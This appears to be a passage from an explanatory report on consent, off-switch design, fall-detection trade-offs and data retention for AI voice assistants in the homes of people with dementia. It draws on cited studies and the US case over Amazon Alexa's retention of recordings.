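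The helper may steer the answer, especially if the helper is Anna, who receives the messages. Someone who lives alone may also have no relative to help. In that case, *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* calls for a professional service to step in, and warns against giving the software more consequential decisions instead.

### Watching for assent and distress

If Anna's mother can't follow the explanation even with help, her reactions still count. Process consent, a method by the nursing researcher Jan Dewing, treats agreement as something to keep checking. The prison study sets out five steps, which a home care service could adapt:

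1. Learn about the person's life, and get permission from anyone who controls access to her.
2. Establish what she can decide for herself.
3. Explain the proposal and seek her initial consent.
4. Keep watching for signs that she has lost capacity or wants to stop.
5. Afterwards, give feedback and support.

*Living restricted lives*, a study in English care homes, used a modified version that includes learning how the person usually expresses consent and how she behaves when she is well or unwell. Without that knowledge, a stranger could mistake her usual politeness for agreement.

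Some researchers look for assent, a sign of willingness from someone who can't give full consent. In *Behaviour-directed interventions for problematic person transfer situations in two dementia care dyads*, a Swedish study of how caregivers help people with dementia to move, the researchers asked for assent close to each video recording. They treated increased anxiety or agitation, or unclear wishes, as reasons to exclude someone. *An integrated intervention of computerized cognitive training and physical exercise*, a protocol for people with Alzheimer's disease, goes further. If a participant shows signs of dissent, the session ends and their consent is automatically considered withdrawn.

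In June, Anna's mother might chat happily to the speaker, or she might cover it with a tea towel and lower her voice. Covering it should count as a refusal, even if she can't explain what bothers her. But these methods rely on a researcher being in the room during a session, and the speaker is there day and night, usually with nobody else around but her. The home care worker can look for such signs at each visit. The assistant could also be set to explain itself once, pause all sharing and notify Northside if she asks who is talking or tells it to stop listening.

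The sleep message is more difficult because it is sent silently, so she has nothing to react to. If she seems relaxed around the speaker, she probably doesn't mind talking to it, but that isn't evidence that she accepts the report to Anna. Process consent is therefore a reasonable safeguard for the conversations but a poor one for derived data.

### Instructions written in advance

Anna's mother could also have recorded in January what she wanted to happen later. The experts in the 2021 study recommended advance directives for technologies that monitor people or use AI, and an assessment of the person's values early in dementia.

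Berridge, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care*, built Let's Talk Tech, a web tool for planning technology use in advance. A person with mild dementia and a care partner go through it together, without a professional. It covers location tracking, home sensors, webcams and companion robots that use AI. For each technology, the pair read about what it does and its main benefits and risks, and discuss how they feel about it. The person with dementia then records whether she would want it, and on what conditions. The tool also offers alternatives that don't use the technology, so accepting it isn't the only way to get support. At the end, the pair receive a summary that they can change later.

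The researchers invited 110 people with mild Alzheimer's disease, of whom 33 enrolled and 29 completed the study with their care partners. All the pairs finished the four modules. About half said some of it was uncomfortable, and all of those thought it was worth the discomfort. According to Berridge, care partners' knowledge of the other person's preferences improved by 30.5%. The study had no comparison group, so part of the gain could come from answering the same questions twice.

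Preferences varied widely among the 16 participants whose answers Berridge published. One refused all seven technologies, while another accepted six and was unsure about the seventh. A care service that applied one default to "people with dementia" would seriously misjudge what at least one of these two wanted.

All 29 pairs lived together, and all but one were couples, so the results may not apply to someone who lives alone. That person would have to find a partner for the exercise, perhaps a friend or a nurse. People also need to use the tool early in the disease. Two care partners said the person with dementia was already in the middle stages and needed much more help to answer. The researchers interviewed people an average of four days after they had used the tool, and by then six of the 29 with dementia couldn't remember it well enough to say how easy it had been. A written summary is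 useful for this reason, provided other people can find it. In a later study, *Sharing Patient Technology Preferences With Dementia Care Networks*, Berridge, Turner and colleagues (2025) showed a summary to 32 clinicians. Thirty wanted one for their own patients, and 25 wanted it in the electronic health record.

Stronger evidence may come from a randomised trial, described in Veeva's *The Let's Talk Tech Tool to Support Decision Making About Technology Use*, that compares the tool with usual care in 120 pairs. The trial started in February 2025 and is expected to finish in April 2026, according to MediFind's *Mechanistic Study of the Let's Talk Tech Dyadic Behavioral Intervention*.

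With such a summary, Northside would know in June, for example, that Anna's mother had accepted a weekly line about sleep and rejected cameras. But people find it hard to imagine their future selves, and their priorities may change with the illness. *Emerging Technologies and Vulnerabilities in Older Adults Without Cognitive Impairments* (Fasoli, De Luca and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 qualitative studies and compared the results with a similar review of people with cognitive disorders. People without cognitive impairments gave more weight to moral and relational concerns, including threats to privacy. The comparison didn't follow the same people before and after a diagnosis, so it only hints at how one person's priorities might change.

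It seems safest to treat an earlier refusal differently from an earlier acceptance. If Anna's mother ruled out cameras in January, Northside shouldn't install one in June just because she no longer seems to notice such things. If she accepted the speaker in January and it frightens her in June, the speaker should go. Some people might object that in January she understood the benefits better and could have foreseen the fear. If she had written then, "Keep the fall alarm even if I complain," there would be a case for trying to honour that, at least while someone looks for a less frightening alarm. It's hard to see what could justify doing the same for a weekly line about sleep.

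### When someone else decides

A proxy decides on behalf of someone who lacks capacity. National law determines who may act as a proxy, and being the person's daughter may not be enough. In England, next of kin have no general right to consent for an adult.

The main danger is a conflict of interest. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* points out that when cameras are placed in residents' rooms in care facilities, the power to consent usually passes to a representative, most often the relative who wanted the monitoring. If Anna asked for the messages, receives them and then consents to them for her mother, nobody else has checked her decision. Even a conscientious proxy may agree to something the older person would have refused, because, as Berridge and colleagues note, older people tend to judge their own risks differently from those around them.

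Professionals are often unsure what to do as well. In the survey of investigators in Washington State, 31 of 41 had not known what to recommend when a person lacked the capacity to consent to a monitoring device.

A proxy can do better if she is asked to work out what the person would have chosen. In a study of monitoring in dementia care homes, *Moving beyond 'safety' versus 'autonomy'*, the researcher first asked a consultee, usually a relative, whether the resident might be interested in taking part. Northside could similarly ask Anna, "What would your mother have said about this?" That is easier to answer honestly than "Do you agree?", especially with the January summary in front of her. Someone who doesn't receive the messages, such as the family doctor, could confirm the decision, which should cover only this use and have a review date.

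In June, then, the nurse would first help Anna's mother to decide for herself. If she couldn't, whoever has legal authority would decide, guided by the January instructions, though her distress could still override that decision.

### Should the assistant listen for decline?

All of this depends on somebody noticing that Anna's mother has begun to forget. When someone lives alone, months might pass before anyone does. The assistant talks to her every day, and changes in speech can be a sign of dementia, so it might pick up a problem in March, while she can still take part in a review and write instructions that reflect her own judgement.

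But listening for decline is a further use of health data, and consent to reminders or to the sleep message doesn't cover it. *Measuring Cognitive Status from Speech in a Smart Home Environment* (2021) acknowledges that informed consent is trickier with users who may have, or develop, dementia. In the 2021 study with 21 experts, 18 put home audio recording, for purposes that included detecting cognitive change, among the six technologies that most warrant a conversation with the older person, more than chose any other technology.

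Among the 825 people surveyed in 2020, 57.9% were somewhat or very comfortable with their main support person recording audio at home to detect changes in brain health. This was the lowest figure for any technology in the survey. People living alone were less comfortable than others, although Berridge and colleagues don't report this difference after adjusting for characteristics such as sex and marriage.

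Even a fairly good detector would give many false warnings. If 50 of 1,000 users developed memory problems in a year, and the detector caught 80% of them but wrongly flagged 10% of the other 950, it would flag 40 people correctly and 95 wrongly. About 70% of its warnings would be false. These rates are invented, but false warnings typically outnumber correct ones when a condition is uncommon.

A false warning can do harm even if a doctor later dismisses it. Participants in *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* were reluctant to share sensor data, partly because it could lead others to question their independence. A relative who already wants more control could use a warning to justify no longer asking what the older person wants.

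There are less intrusive ways to prompt a review. Northside could schedule a visit every six months for everyone, and the home care worker could report that a client no longer knows what the speaker is. The quarterly consent review would also reveal some problems, for instance if Anna's mother asked who Anna was. An assistant could even assess memory openly, so that the person at least knows what the questions are for. *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) describes one that interviews people about symptoms of dementia, much as a specialist would.

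Listening for decline should therefore be off unless the person has asked for it in a separate decision. Some people will want it, and denying it to them would be paternalistic. The assistant could ask in January, "If I notice that you're having more trouble remembering things, may I suggest that your nurse visits you?" The nurse would get a request for a visit but no score, and Anna would get nothing. By June, her mother may have forgotten this agreement as well, so the nurse should begin the visit by explaining why she has come.

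## What must an off switch do?

If Anna's mother covers the speaker with a tea towel, it will probably still pick up what she says, because sound passes through cloth. She needs a switch that works, and its designer first has to know what she wants to stop. "Off" can mean at least five things:

| What she wants | What should halt | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Stop talking | Speech, ringing reminders and unprompted remarks | Listening for the wake word |
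| Stop listening | The microphone, including the wake word detector | Reminders set earlier, which need only a clock and a loudspeaker |
| Stop sending | Everything that leaves the home, such as recordings, transcripts and scores | Whatever runs on the device itself |
| Stop analysing | The software that scores her mood, memory or routine, including from old recordings | Ordinary conversation |
| Leave the service | All of the above, plus her account and any messages to relatives | Care from the organisation by other means |

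A mute button usually only stops the device from listening. Unplugging the speaker also stops it from talking and sending data, but a server can go on analysing recordings it already has. A developer can let people turn off the analysis alone if it is separate from the conversation, as in Welzijn.AI, where van Dijk and colleagues use different modules for the two. Testers should also check that a device told to stop sending data doesn't save transcripts and upload them later.

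Even getting a voice assistant to stop talking can be difficult. Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024), in *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, put 15 Amazon Echo Dots in the homes of 19 people aged 66 to 94 for four weeks. Eleven of the speakers went to people living alone. Of 251 exchanges about reminders, 88 failed, and in 69 of those the person was trying to stop a reminder that was already ringing. People said "Thank you" or "I got it", which Alexa didn't treat as a request to stop. A 73-year-old woman told it twice that she had taken her medicine, then tried "Cancel medicine", and finally silenced it with "Cancel the alert". A large language model can interpret such phrases, but it can stop the reminder only if the developer lets it control reminders.

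### Voice, app, button or plug

The common controls differ in how much effort they take and in how far she can trust them:

| Control | Can she use it from her chair? | Can she see that it worked? | Can someone undo it from elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken command | Yes, if the device picks it up | Only from a light or a reply | Yes |
| App setting | Yes, with a smartphone | Only on the phone | Yes, including anyone with her password |
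| Software mute button | Only if the speaker is within reach | Only from a light that software controls | Yes, by changing the software |
| Hardware cut-off | Only if the speaker is within reach | Yes, if the break in the circuit is visible | No |
| Lens cover | Only if the camera is within reach | Yes | No |
| Microphone cover | Only if the speaker is within reach | She sees the cover, but not whether it blocks sound | No |

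A spoken command suits someone who is in bed or has stiff fingers, but it can't turn the microphone back on once it is off. An app setting requires a smartphone and disappears if the maker stops offering it.

Of the 17 smart speaker users interviewed for *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub, 2018), 11 knew about the mute button and two used it. The one who used it most did so to stop a child playing with the speaker. Two others found the button during the interview and assumed it would silence the speaker's voice, as on a television remote, rather than turn off its microphone. A label reading "Microphone off" would probably help more than a crossed-out symbol.

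Nine of the users would have thought first of unplugging the speaker. One considered that safer "because I understand how electricity works". In *Unplug, Mute, Avoid*, Alorini, Wu and colleagues (2025) found similar habits among 16 Saudi users aged 19 to 55, some of whom avoided talking to the device. But unplugging is a poor routine for an older person, because the socket may be behind a sideboard and the speaker has to restart before she can use it again.

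*Tangible Privacy* (Ahmad, Farzan and colleagues, 2020) proposed controls that people can work by touch and whose effect they can be sure of. *Tangible Privacy for Smart Voice Assistants* (Ahmad, Akter and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 261 people in the United States each saw one of six imaginary speakers and were asked to picture a private talk with a friend in a hotel room. Some speakers had a physical microphone switch, while others relied on a phone app. The physical switch raised usability ratings by about 11 points out of 100, and people trusted it more and felt more in control. Usability and the sense of control did not differ significantly between speakers that showed their state with a visible plug, a light or a message on the phone.

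*Powering for Privacy* (Do, Arora and colleagues, 2023) describes a microphone that lets people see when it is disconnected. It sits in a hinged case and is powered by light. Closing the case breaks the wire at the hinge. Sixteen people who worried about eavesdropping tried this design and an Echo Dot with a mute button, then rated how confident they were that each microphone picked up nothing when muted. The median rating was 5 for the hinged case and 2.5 for the Echo Dot.

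The researchers hadn't told participants that the Echo also has an internal hardware cut-off, so much of the difference may reflect what people could see rather than how well each device protected them. A few participants suspected the visible break was a trick. The test took place in a laboratory, where a hidden researcher made the new microphone appear to work, and many participants had a background in computer science. The real prototype needs light, so it wouldn't work for someone calling for help in the dark.

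None of these experiments set out to test older people's hands, eyes or hearing, but participants did complain that the colour indicator on the hinged case was slow and hard to notice, and someone with cataracts would presumably find it harder. A switch for an older person should move far enough for her to feel the difference, show its state in large words as well as colour, and confirm the change aloud. Tiefenau and Gerlitz (2019), in *Making Privacy Graspable*, hypothesise that people would mute a speaker more often if they could do it by placing an object on top. This might also suit stiff fingers better than a small button.

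A physical control also requires the user to get up. Ahmad and colleagues cite an earlier study whose participants would have preferred a phone app for this reason. This objection is stronger for someone who uses a walker, and a simple remote control beside her chair could help.

She may also forget to switch the device off. *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* (Do, Wu et al., 2026) reports that most people who cover their webcams by hand forget to cover them again after a call. In a trial, 20 such people trusted a cover that closed by itself more than one they had to remember to close. The paper recommends that sensors switch off automatically and switch on only when the person does something deliberate. That is good advice for a camera used for video calls, but a device meant to notice a fall would miss one that happened while its sensors were off.

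### Recording by mistake

Another reason to want an off switch is that a device can mistake other sounds for its wake word. Ahmad and colleagues recount that in 2018 Alexa misinterpreted a Portland family's private conversation as a series of commands, recorded it and sent it to one of their contacts.

The rate of false activations depends heavily on the device, the wake word and whether the television is on. Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of television to several smart speakers, repeating every episode. The worst device activated by mistake at 54 different points, or about once every two and a half hours. If Anna's mother had that speaker and watched television for six hours a day, she could expect at most two or three false activations daily. The actual number would be lower, because most of the mistakes occurred in under a quarter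 of the repeats. Echo Dots listening for "Alexa" made fewer mistakes than those listening for "Echo".

In real homes, Mahmood and colleagues counted only 15 false activations, about one per speaker in four weeks. People reacted aloud to 40% of them. They may have ignored some of the others, but they may also have missed some, so a recording light alone isn't enough. A short tone when recording starts would alert someone who isn't looking at the speaker.

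The same speakers failed to pick up 69 requests, and people used the wrong name, "Alexis", another 49 times. For these users, being ignored was therefore far more common than being recorded by accident. *A Theoretical Framework for Acoustic Neighbor Embeddings* (2024) points out that a stricter wake word detector misses more genuine calls, so a longer name is a better place to start. "Anne" is easily confused with "and". "Anastasia" avoids that problem but is harder to remember.

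Newer systems add a second check after the wake word. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026) describes one from Samsung that learns from users' reactions, such as "stop" or silence. At one setting, the learning raised the share of unintended activations it caught from 25% to 41%, and reduced the share of genuine requests it blocked, in noise or unclear speech, from 10.9% to 6.5%. The check still missed more than half of unintended activations, and because it examines a transcript, it can prevent an unwanted answer but not the recording. It also rejects requests silently, which is a serious fault if the request was a call for help. A device in the home of someone living alone should at least ask whether the person meant to speak to it.

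### What if she falls during a pause?

Because Anna's mother lives alone, switching off the microphone may disable the only thing in her flat that would detect a fall. In a shared home, it would be only a minor inconvenience.

Using the switch can also set off a false alarm. The Welzijn.AI group envisaged a system that would signal unusually long periods without interaction. If the software counts a paused afternoon as time without interaction, Anna gets a worrying message because her mother wanted to talk to a friend in private. After two or three of these messages, her mother may well stop using the switch. But if the software ignores paused time, her mother could fall during a pause and lie on the floor until somebody visits.

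Leaving the microphone on doesn't solve this, because the Echo Dots missed many ordinary requests. Someone on the bathroom floor is further away and may be unable to shout. A separate alarm button would help only if she wears it.

One workable design has two controls. A large pause button stops the microphone for an hour, and further presses add time, up to a limit she sets in advance. The display shows "Not listening until 3 o'clock". A separate slide switch breaks the microphone's circuit until she moves it back, and no software can override it.

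When a user chooses the limit on a pause, she is choosing roughly how long she is prepared to lie on the floor after a fall before anyone checks. Suppose she pauses the device for two hours at 2:00 and falls at 2:05. At 4:00 the loudspeaker, which still works, asks her to press the button. It asks again at 4:15, and at 4:30 someone from Northside phones her, 2 hours and 25 minutes after the fall. With a four-hour pause, the delay would be 4 hours and 25 minutes. She may find either delay acceptable, especially if she wears the alarm button, but she should be told how long it could be before she chooses a limit.

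When the pause ends, it seems better to ask her to press the button than to turn the microphone back on automatically. Automatic restarting would be safer after a fall, but it would break the rule that only a deliberate act should start the microphone, and her friend might still be there. It could be offered to people who prefer it, with a spoken warning first.

Everyone involved also has to agree beforehand on what a pause tells other people:

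| What happens | What the device does | What others learn |
|---|---|---|
| She pauses it within her limit | Shows the end time and leaves the pause out of any count of silence | Nothing |
| The pause ends and she presses the button | Starts listening again | Nothing |
| The pause ends and she doesn't respond | Asks aloud twice, with a flashing light in case she can't hear | Northside phones her, and contacts Anna only if there is no answer |
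| She moves the slide switch to off | Tells her that the speaker can no longer notice a problem | Northside learns that it is off and phones every morning instead |
| The power or internet fails | Can't report anything | Northside notices the missing signal and phones her about a fault |

For "Nothing" in the first two rows to be true, the device has to do the counting itself and send the same "still working" signal during a pause as at any other time. Otherwise a server would build up a list of her pauses, and a pause every Thursday afternoon could suggest that she regularly does something private then. Anna should know the rule, even though she won't know about the pauses.

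Another way to reduce the conflict is to use a sensor that can't pick up speech. Do, Wu and colleagues describe PrivacyMic, whose circuits let through only sounds that people can't hear, but they doubt that people would trust it, since few users can tell what a filter inside a circuit is doing. In principle, such a sensor could keep running during a pause. A developer would have to show that it detects falls, and the user would have to agree separately to leave it on, because most people who press "off" expect everything to stop.

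### When someone comes to visit

The professional caregiver in the Welzijn.AI session wanted the device to shut down automatically when several people are present. A good argument for this is that a visitor can phone for help, so the older person needs monitoring least at those times.

To switch itself off for visitors, the device has to detect that somebody has arrived. If it does so by telling voices apart, it must analyse the visitor's voice before it can stop listening. It will record her first words, miss a visitor who says nothing, and perhaps shut down when it hears a newsreader on television or radio. Once the microphone is off, it also can't detect that she has left. A camera would avoid some of these mistakes but collect even more data.

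The device could also use signs of a visitor that don't require listening. Home care visits follow a timetable, so it could offer a pause when one is due, and the doorbell could prompt the same offer: "Shall I stop listening while you have company?" The resident decides, and the pause ends in the usual way. These signals can produce a record of who comes and when, which the device should delete once the pause is over. Offering a pause is safer than shutting down automatically, because the visitor may be someone the resident fears. She should be able to leave the microphone on without explaining why.

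Visitors need to know about the device before they can object to it. A notice by the door works for a home care worker, who comes often and can read it once, but a friend may walk past without reading it. A spoken announcement is harder to miss, but playing it for every guest could embarrass the owner. A switch whose setting is visible from across the room helps everyone, and the hotel experiment suggests that guests would trust a physical switch more than an app they can't see.

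Accidental recordings of visitors also raise a legal problem. In *Srry, you woke me…*, Andrew Cormack, a regulatory adviser at Jisc, which provides digital services for education in Britain, describes an Apple assistant that woke whenever someone said "theory". European regulators' guidance treats the wake word as consent, but a guest who sets off a device by accident hasn't agreed to anything. Cormack argues that the only possible legal ground is legitimate interest, which obliges the data controller to inform the guest at that moment. The device could apologise, say where to find more information, and ask whether it may use a few seconds of sound to find out what went wrong. It would delete the recording unless the guest clearly said yes.

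A guest mode is a compromise between full operation and a pause. Because the name is vague, the maker has to state which of the five kinds of "off" it includes. A sensible version would stop analysing and storing conversation but still respond to a call for help. This also protects the resident's own scores, since the system could otherwise treat a nurse's tired voice as a sign of the resident's low mood. Guest mode should also restrict what the assistant says. Larubbio and colleagues cite a design study in which older people wanted to control whether an assistant repeats private information when someone they don't trust is nearby. For example, the assistant can hold a reminder about incontinence pads until a neighbour has left, or replace it with "You have a message".

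Keeping the speaker out of the bedroom and bathroom also protects the privacy of the resident and anyone helping her wash, but it makes falls in those rooms harder to detect. Three people in the Echo Dot study lived in studios, which may have no other room for the speaker. In such a flat, a home care worker can't step out of range to take a phone call or help with a dressing.

She is also in a weaker position than a friend, who can suggest going out for coffee. If her employer supplied the speaker, she may worry that it uses the device to check how long she stays or what she says, and asking for a pause could make her look as if she had something to hide. Northside could pause the speaker by default during personal care, let the resident choose otherwise, and promise in writing not to use recordings to judge its staff.

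## How should recordings, transcripts and memories be stored?

All four participants in the Welzijn.AI session gave money to "safe data storage", but a developer first has to decide what to store. Northside, for example, can most easily keep its promise not to judge staff by recordings if it has none.

### What the system holds

Take the woman who says, "My knee kept me awake again." Her remark can end up in five kinds of record.

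The recording reveals the most, because it captures how she spoke as well as what she said. In their first paper on Welzijn.AI, van Dijk and colleagues planned to analyse pitch, loudness, pauses, the frequency of certain words and the complexity of sentences, which earlier research had linked to mental disorders. Anyone who keeps a recording for ten years could analyse it with software that doesn't exist yet, for illnesses she never agreed to be checked for.

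A transcript omits the speaker's pitch and loudness but keeps her word choice and sentence structure, so deleting the audio removes only some of the health information. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, treats both voice recordings and their transcripts as sensitive biometric data.

A large language model doesn't normally retain a conversation after it ends, so the software around it keeps a separate record of notes, such as "has a bad knee" or "husband Jan died in 2019". The software adds the relevant notes to the text the model receives next time. These notes make the assistant better company, but they are also a short summary of her private life. Mistakes can persist in them, so the assistant may ask about the misheard "niece" for months. She should be able to ask "What do you remember about me?" and correct the notes.

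Derived data, such as a pain score, can be more revealing than the remark it came from, because a series of scores shows a trend. Even without any speech, the times of use in logs, the records that software keeps of its own activity, show when a user gets up and when she is away. Developers also sometimes write the full text of a request into an error log while looking for a fault, then forget it is there.

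A care organisation could start from these rules:

| Record | Keep it? | Where and for how long | How it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | No, unless she has agreed to a separate use | In working memory, until the transcript is ready | The system overwrites it |
| Transcript | Briefly | On the machine that produces the replies, for seven days | Automatically, or sooner if she asks |
| Memory notes | Yes, if she wants them | In her home if the device can hold them, until she removes them | By voice, one at a time or all at once |
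| Derived data | Only if somebody uses it | With the care organisation, for three months | Automatically, or together with the remark it came from |
| Technical logs | Yes, but without her words | With whoever maintains the system, for two weeks | Automatically |
| Consent records and access logs | Yes | Apart from the other data, until a year after the use ends | Automatically |

The periods are proposals, not legal limits, and the seven days for transcripts are a compromise. Van Dijk and colleagues planned to use software that shows which of a person's words led to a score. A nurse can't check a score this way once the words are gone, so deleting them immediately protects privacy but makes mistakes harder to correct. Northside could also store only the phrase that decided the score.

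A score copied into a medical file becomes subject to the rules for medical records. In the Netherlands, for example, care providers generally have to keep these records for 20 years. A nurse should therefore copy only what she needs for treatment.

### Collecting less and protecting the rest

Data minimisation means collecting and keeping no more than a purpose requires. Anna's weekly message needs one line about her mother's sleep. If the device can work that out itself, Northside never has to store the breakfast conversation. *Designing for dignity* (Joseph, 2025) argues that minimal collection and local storage should be the default settings in elder care, because most people never change the defaults. This is an opinion article, but its advice is much easier to follow at the design stage than later.

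Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Encrypting data on its way to a server protects it from interception, and encrypting the disk protects it if the disk is stolen. But the server normally has to unscramble a transcript before a language model can use it, so encryption offers little protection against the organisation that runs the server or an intruder with a valid password.

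Separating identifiers means filing the transcripts under a number, such as client 4827, and keeping the list of names in another database with different passwords. A thief who gets only the transcripts then doesn't have the list of names. This protection is limited because people identify themselves when they talk. Most neighbours could identify the speaker from "Anna is coming on Thursday, after her shift at the bakery." European law still treats such data as personal for this reason.

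An access log records who opened which file and when. Staff who know about the log are less likely to look up a neighbour out of curiosity, and it helps an investigator afterwards, provided somebody reads it. It doesn't determine who should have permission to open the files.

### Why deleting a recording may not delete what she said

In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) against Amazon, the US Department of Justice alleged that Alexa's default settings kept adults' and children's recordings and transcripts indefinitely, even if nobody had used the account for years. Until mid-2019, Amazon allegedly kept the transcripts when users deleted their recordings, and continued to use those transcripts to improve its products. The text and the play button both disappeared from the user's screen, so people had good reason to think that the transcript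 and the recording were gone.

According to the complaint, Amazon also failed to delete some location data from the Alexa app. It discovered in February 2018 that copies in secondary storage were not being deleted, wrongly considered the problem fixed that October, and was still dealing with deletion errors in early 2022. For about a year, 30,000 employees could open users' voice recordings, though roughly half had no business need to. Encryption wouldn't have prevented this, because Amazon had given them access.

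Amazon paid a $25 million penalty to settle the case. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations in the settlement, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Amazon will pay $25 million in FTC child data-privacy fine* reports that it denied breaking the law.

Amazon's settlement gives older users less protection than children. The claim that Amazon kept recordings too long relied on a law that protects children under 13. Amazon must delete children's profiles that nobody has used for 18 months, unless a parent objects, according to the US Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. Adults can have their voice data deleted if they ask, but the rule on unused profiles doesn't cover them.

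Under the US Department of Justice's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023), a deletion request to Amazon covers transcripts as well as recordings, because transcripts count as voice information. But Amazon may continue to use any "data product" it made before the deletion, including models and derived data. A company under the same terms could therefore delete a recording and keep a mood score it had already calculated from that recording.

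Amazon itself now describes much of what can remain after deletion. Its customer page *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* lists reminders, shopping lists, attachments, and copies of requests that users gave feedback on. Developers of outside apps may keep their own records, and data stored on the speaker may remain. Amazon may also keep copies that it no longer links to the person, and systems it has trained on her data.

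Even if a woman tells Amazon not to save her recordings, it keeps the transcripts for 30 days after the last interaction in a given chat. If she returns to the same chat every week, the 30 days start again each time. Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History* gives voice commands for deleting history, such as "Delete everything I said today", but they don't work with Alexa+, the newer version built on generative AI. With Alexa+, she has to use the app or the privacy settings instead. If her speaker has no screen and she has no phone or computer, she would need someone else's help to delete something she may not want that person to see.

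A developer can avoid much of this by giving every recording a number and attaching that number to everything the system makes from it. When the woman says "Forget what I told you about my knee", the software uses the number to find and delete the transcript, the memory note and the pain score. It also recalculates or deletes the weekly line about sleep. It can't take back a message that Anna has already read, and the assistant should tell the woman so.

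Engineers rarely edit backups, the spare copies kept in case a disk fails, so restoring one can bring back data that someone has deleted. The organisation can keep a list of deletions and apply it again after every restoration. It can also encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy that key when the person leaves the service, which makes their data unreadable in every backup.

To test deletion, someone can tell the assistant that "my purple wheelbarrow squeaks", delete the conversation, and search every database, log and restored backup for the word "wheelbarrow". This search won't find leftover scores, so the tester has to look for those by number. Removing one person's speech from a model already trained on it is much harder, so the practical rule is not to train on anyone's conversations without separate consent.

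### A hospital server, and what "local" means

The system can run in the older person's home, on a care institution's server, or in a commercial cloud, meaning on space rented from a large company. Developers sometimes call either of the first two "local", so buyers should ask where the machine is.

Welzijn.AI is an example of the second arrangement. In their first paper, van Dijk and colleagues planned to run every part of the system, and store all user data, inside the protected server environment of Leiden University Medical Center. The app would connect to the server securely over the internet. The woman's words would leave her home, but they wouldn't go to the company that made the language model.

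This is possible because the hospital can download open models and run them on its own machines. Van Dijk and colleagues first planned to use GEITje, a fully open Dutch language model. In their second paper, they replaced it with Llama 3.3, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, and didn't repeat the statement about where the data would be stored. The architecture was a plan for a system in development, so it doesn't show that a hospital can run such a service reliably for years.

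The model needed a server because of its size. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each, or 35 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each. A small home computer may have eight gigabytes of memory.

### What a small device at home can do

Much smaller models can run on a computer in the home. Naeem, Ruma and colleagues (2026), in *LUMO (Lightweight Unified Multilingual Orchestrator)*, built an assistant that recognises speech, generates a reply and reads it aloud without an internet connection. It runs on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card. On average, the reply began 3.2 seconds after the person stopped talking, and the language model took more than half of that time. The computer used 4.2 watts when idle, which would add up to about 37 kilowatt-hours over a year, so electricity is a minor cost.

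The LUMO assistant made 4.1 transcription errors per 100 words in a quiet room and 14.2 in noise similar to a crowded public place. But the test used short commands, such as "play meditation music", recorded by ten speakers whose ages Naeem and colleagues don't give. Rambling stories are much harder to transcribe. LUMO also reasons poorly and has no long-term memory, which is a serious drawback in a companion.

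A larger model would reason better but reply more slowly. LUMO's language model, TinyLlama, has 1.1 billion parameters and produces 12.3 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second on this computer. Phi-3 Mini has 3.8 billion parameters and produces 2.8 tokens per second. A reply of 25 tokens, or roughly 19 words, therefore takes about two seconds with TinyLlama and nine with Phi-3 Mini. Nine seconds of silence could easily make an older user think the device hadn't heard her. Newer small models would probably give better answers at the same speed, and a more expensive home computer would run larger ones.

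Speech recognition is closer to being good enough. In *Pushing the Limits of On-Device Streaming ASR*, Banfic, Fan and colleagues (2026) compressed an English model from 2.47 to 0.67 gigabytes so that it runs without a graphics chip. It averaged 8.2 errors per 100 words over eight standard tests, with a built-in delay of about half a second. Before compression, the model made 2.3 errors per 100 words on clear audiobooks but 11.8 on recordings of meetings, and a chat across a kitchen is probably more like a meeting. Banfic and colleagues measured speed on 32 cores of a server processor, while a Raspberry Pi 5 has four.

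Small models for other languages are improving too. *Flavors of Moonshine* (2025) reports that tiny models specialised in a single language made 48% fewer errors on average than Whisper Tiny, a general model of similar size. In most cases, they matched or beat a version of Whisper 28 times larger. *Efficient domain-adaptation of Whisper on resource constrained devices* (2026) describes adapting Whisper to one kind of speech and then running it offline on a portable device. This approach improved accuracy on real-world recordings. A developer could try the same with recordings of older speakers, but none of these four studies set out to test how well the models recognise older people's speech.

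### Choosing between home, server and cloud

| | In her home | On the institution's server | In a commercial cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Her words can stay in the flat, but a thief or visitor could take the device | Her words leave the flat, and the institution controls the machines | Her words go to an outside company, whose contract and settings matter a great deal |
| Quality | Adequate for reminders and simple requests, weak for long conversations | Good, if the institution can afford large models | Usually the best, with access to the newest models |
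| Cost | A more expensive device for each person | Expensive to buy and staff, but shared between many users | Little to pay at the start, then fees for as long as people use it |
| Upkeep | Somebody has to update and repair every device | The institution needs technical staff, including at night | The provider does most of it, and can change the service |

Processing data on a device in the home looks best for privacy, but if an update fails, someone who lives alone may have nobody to restart the device. The device also needs a network connection to send an alert.

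An institution's server isn't automatically safer than a cloud either. A small care organisation with one overworked technician may be slow to install security updates. A specialist provider will probably protect the data better, if the contract forbids it to use the conversations for its own purposes. A hospital with a proper technical department is much better able to protect the data itself.

Splitting the work between the device and a server will suit many people. The device can handle the wake word, reminders and the timer for a pause, so these still work when the internet fails. A server can generate the replies, while the memory notes stay in the person's home. The device would send only the notes needed for each reply. If a woman talks about her husband, the server would see his name but wouldn't keep a file on her life.

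### When the maker changes its mind

A buyer may choose home processing and lose it later. Some Echo owners could select "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the speaker process their speech on the device, until Amazon ended the option on 28 March 2025. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution quotes Amazon as saying that it was adding generative AI features that rely on cloud processing.

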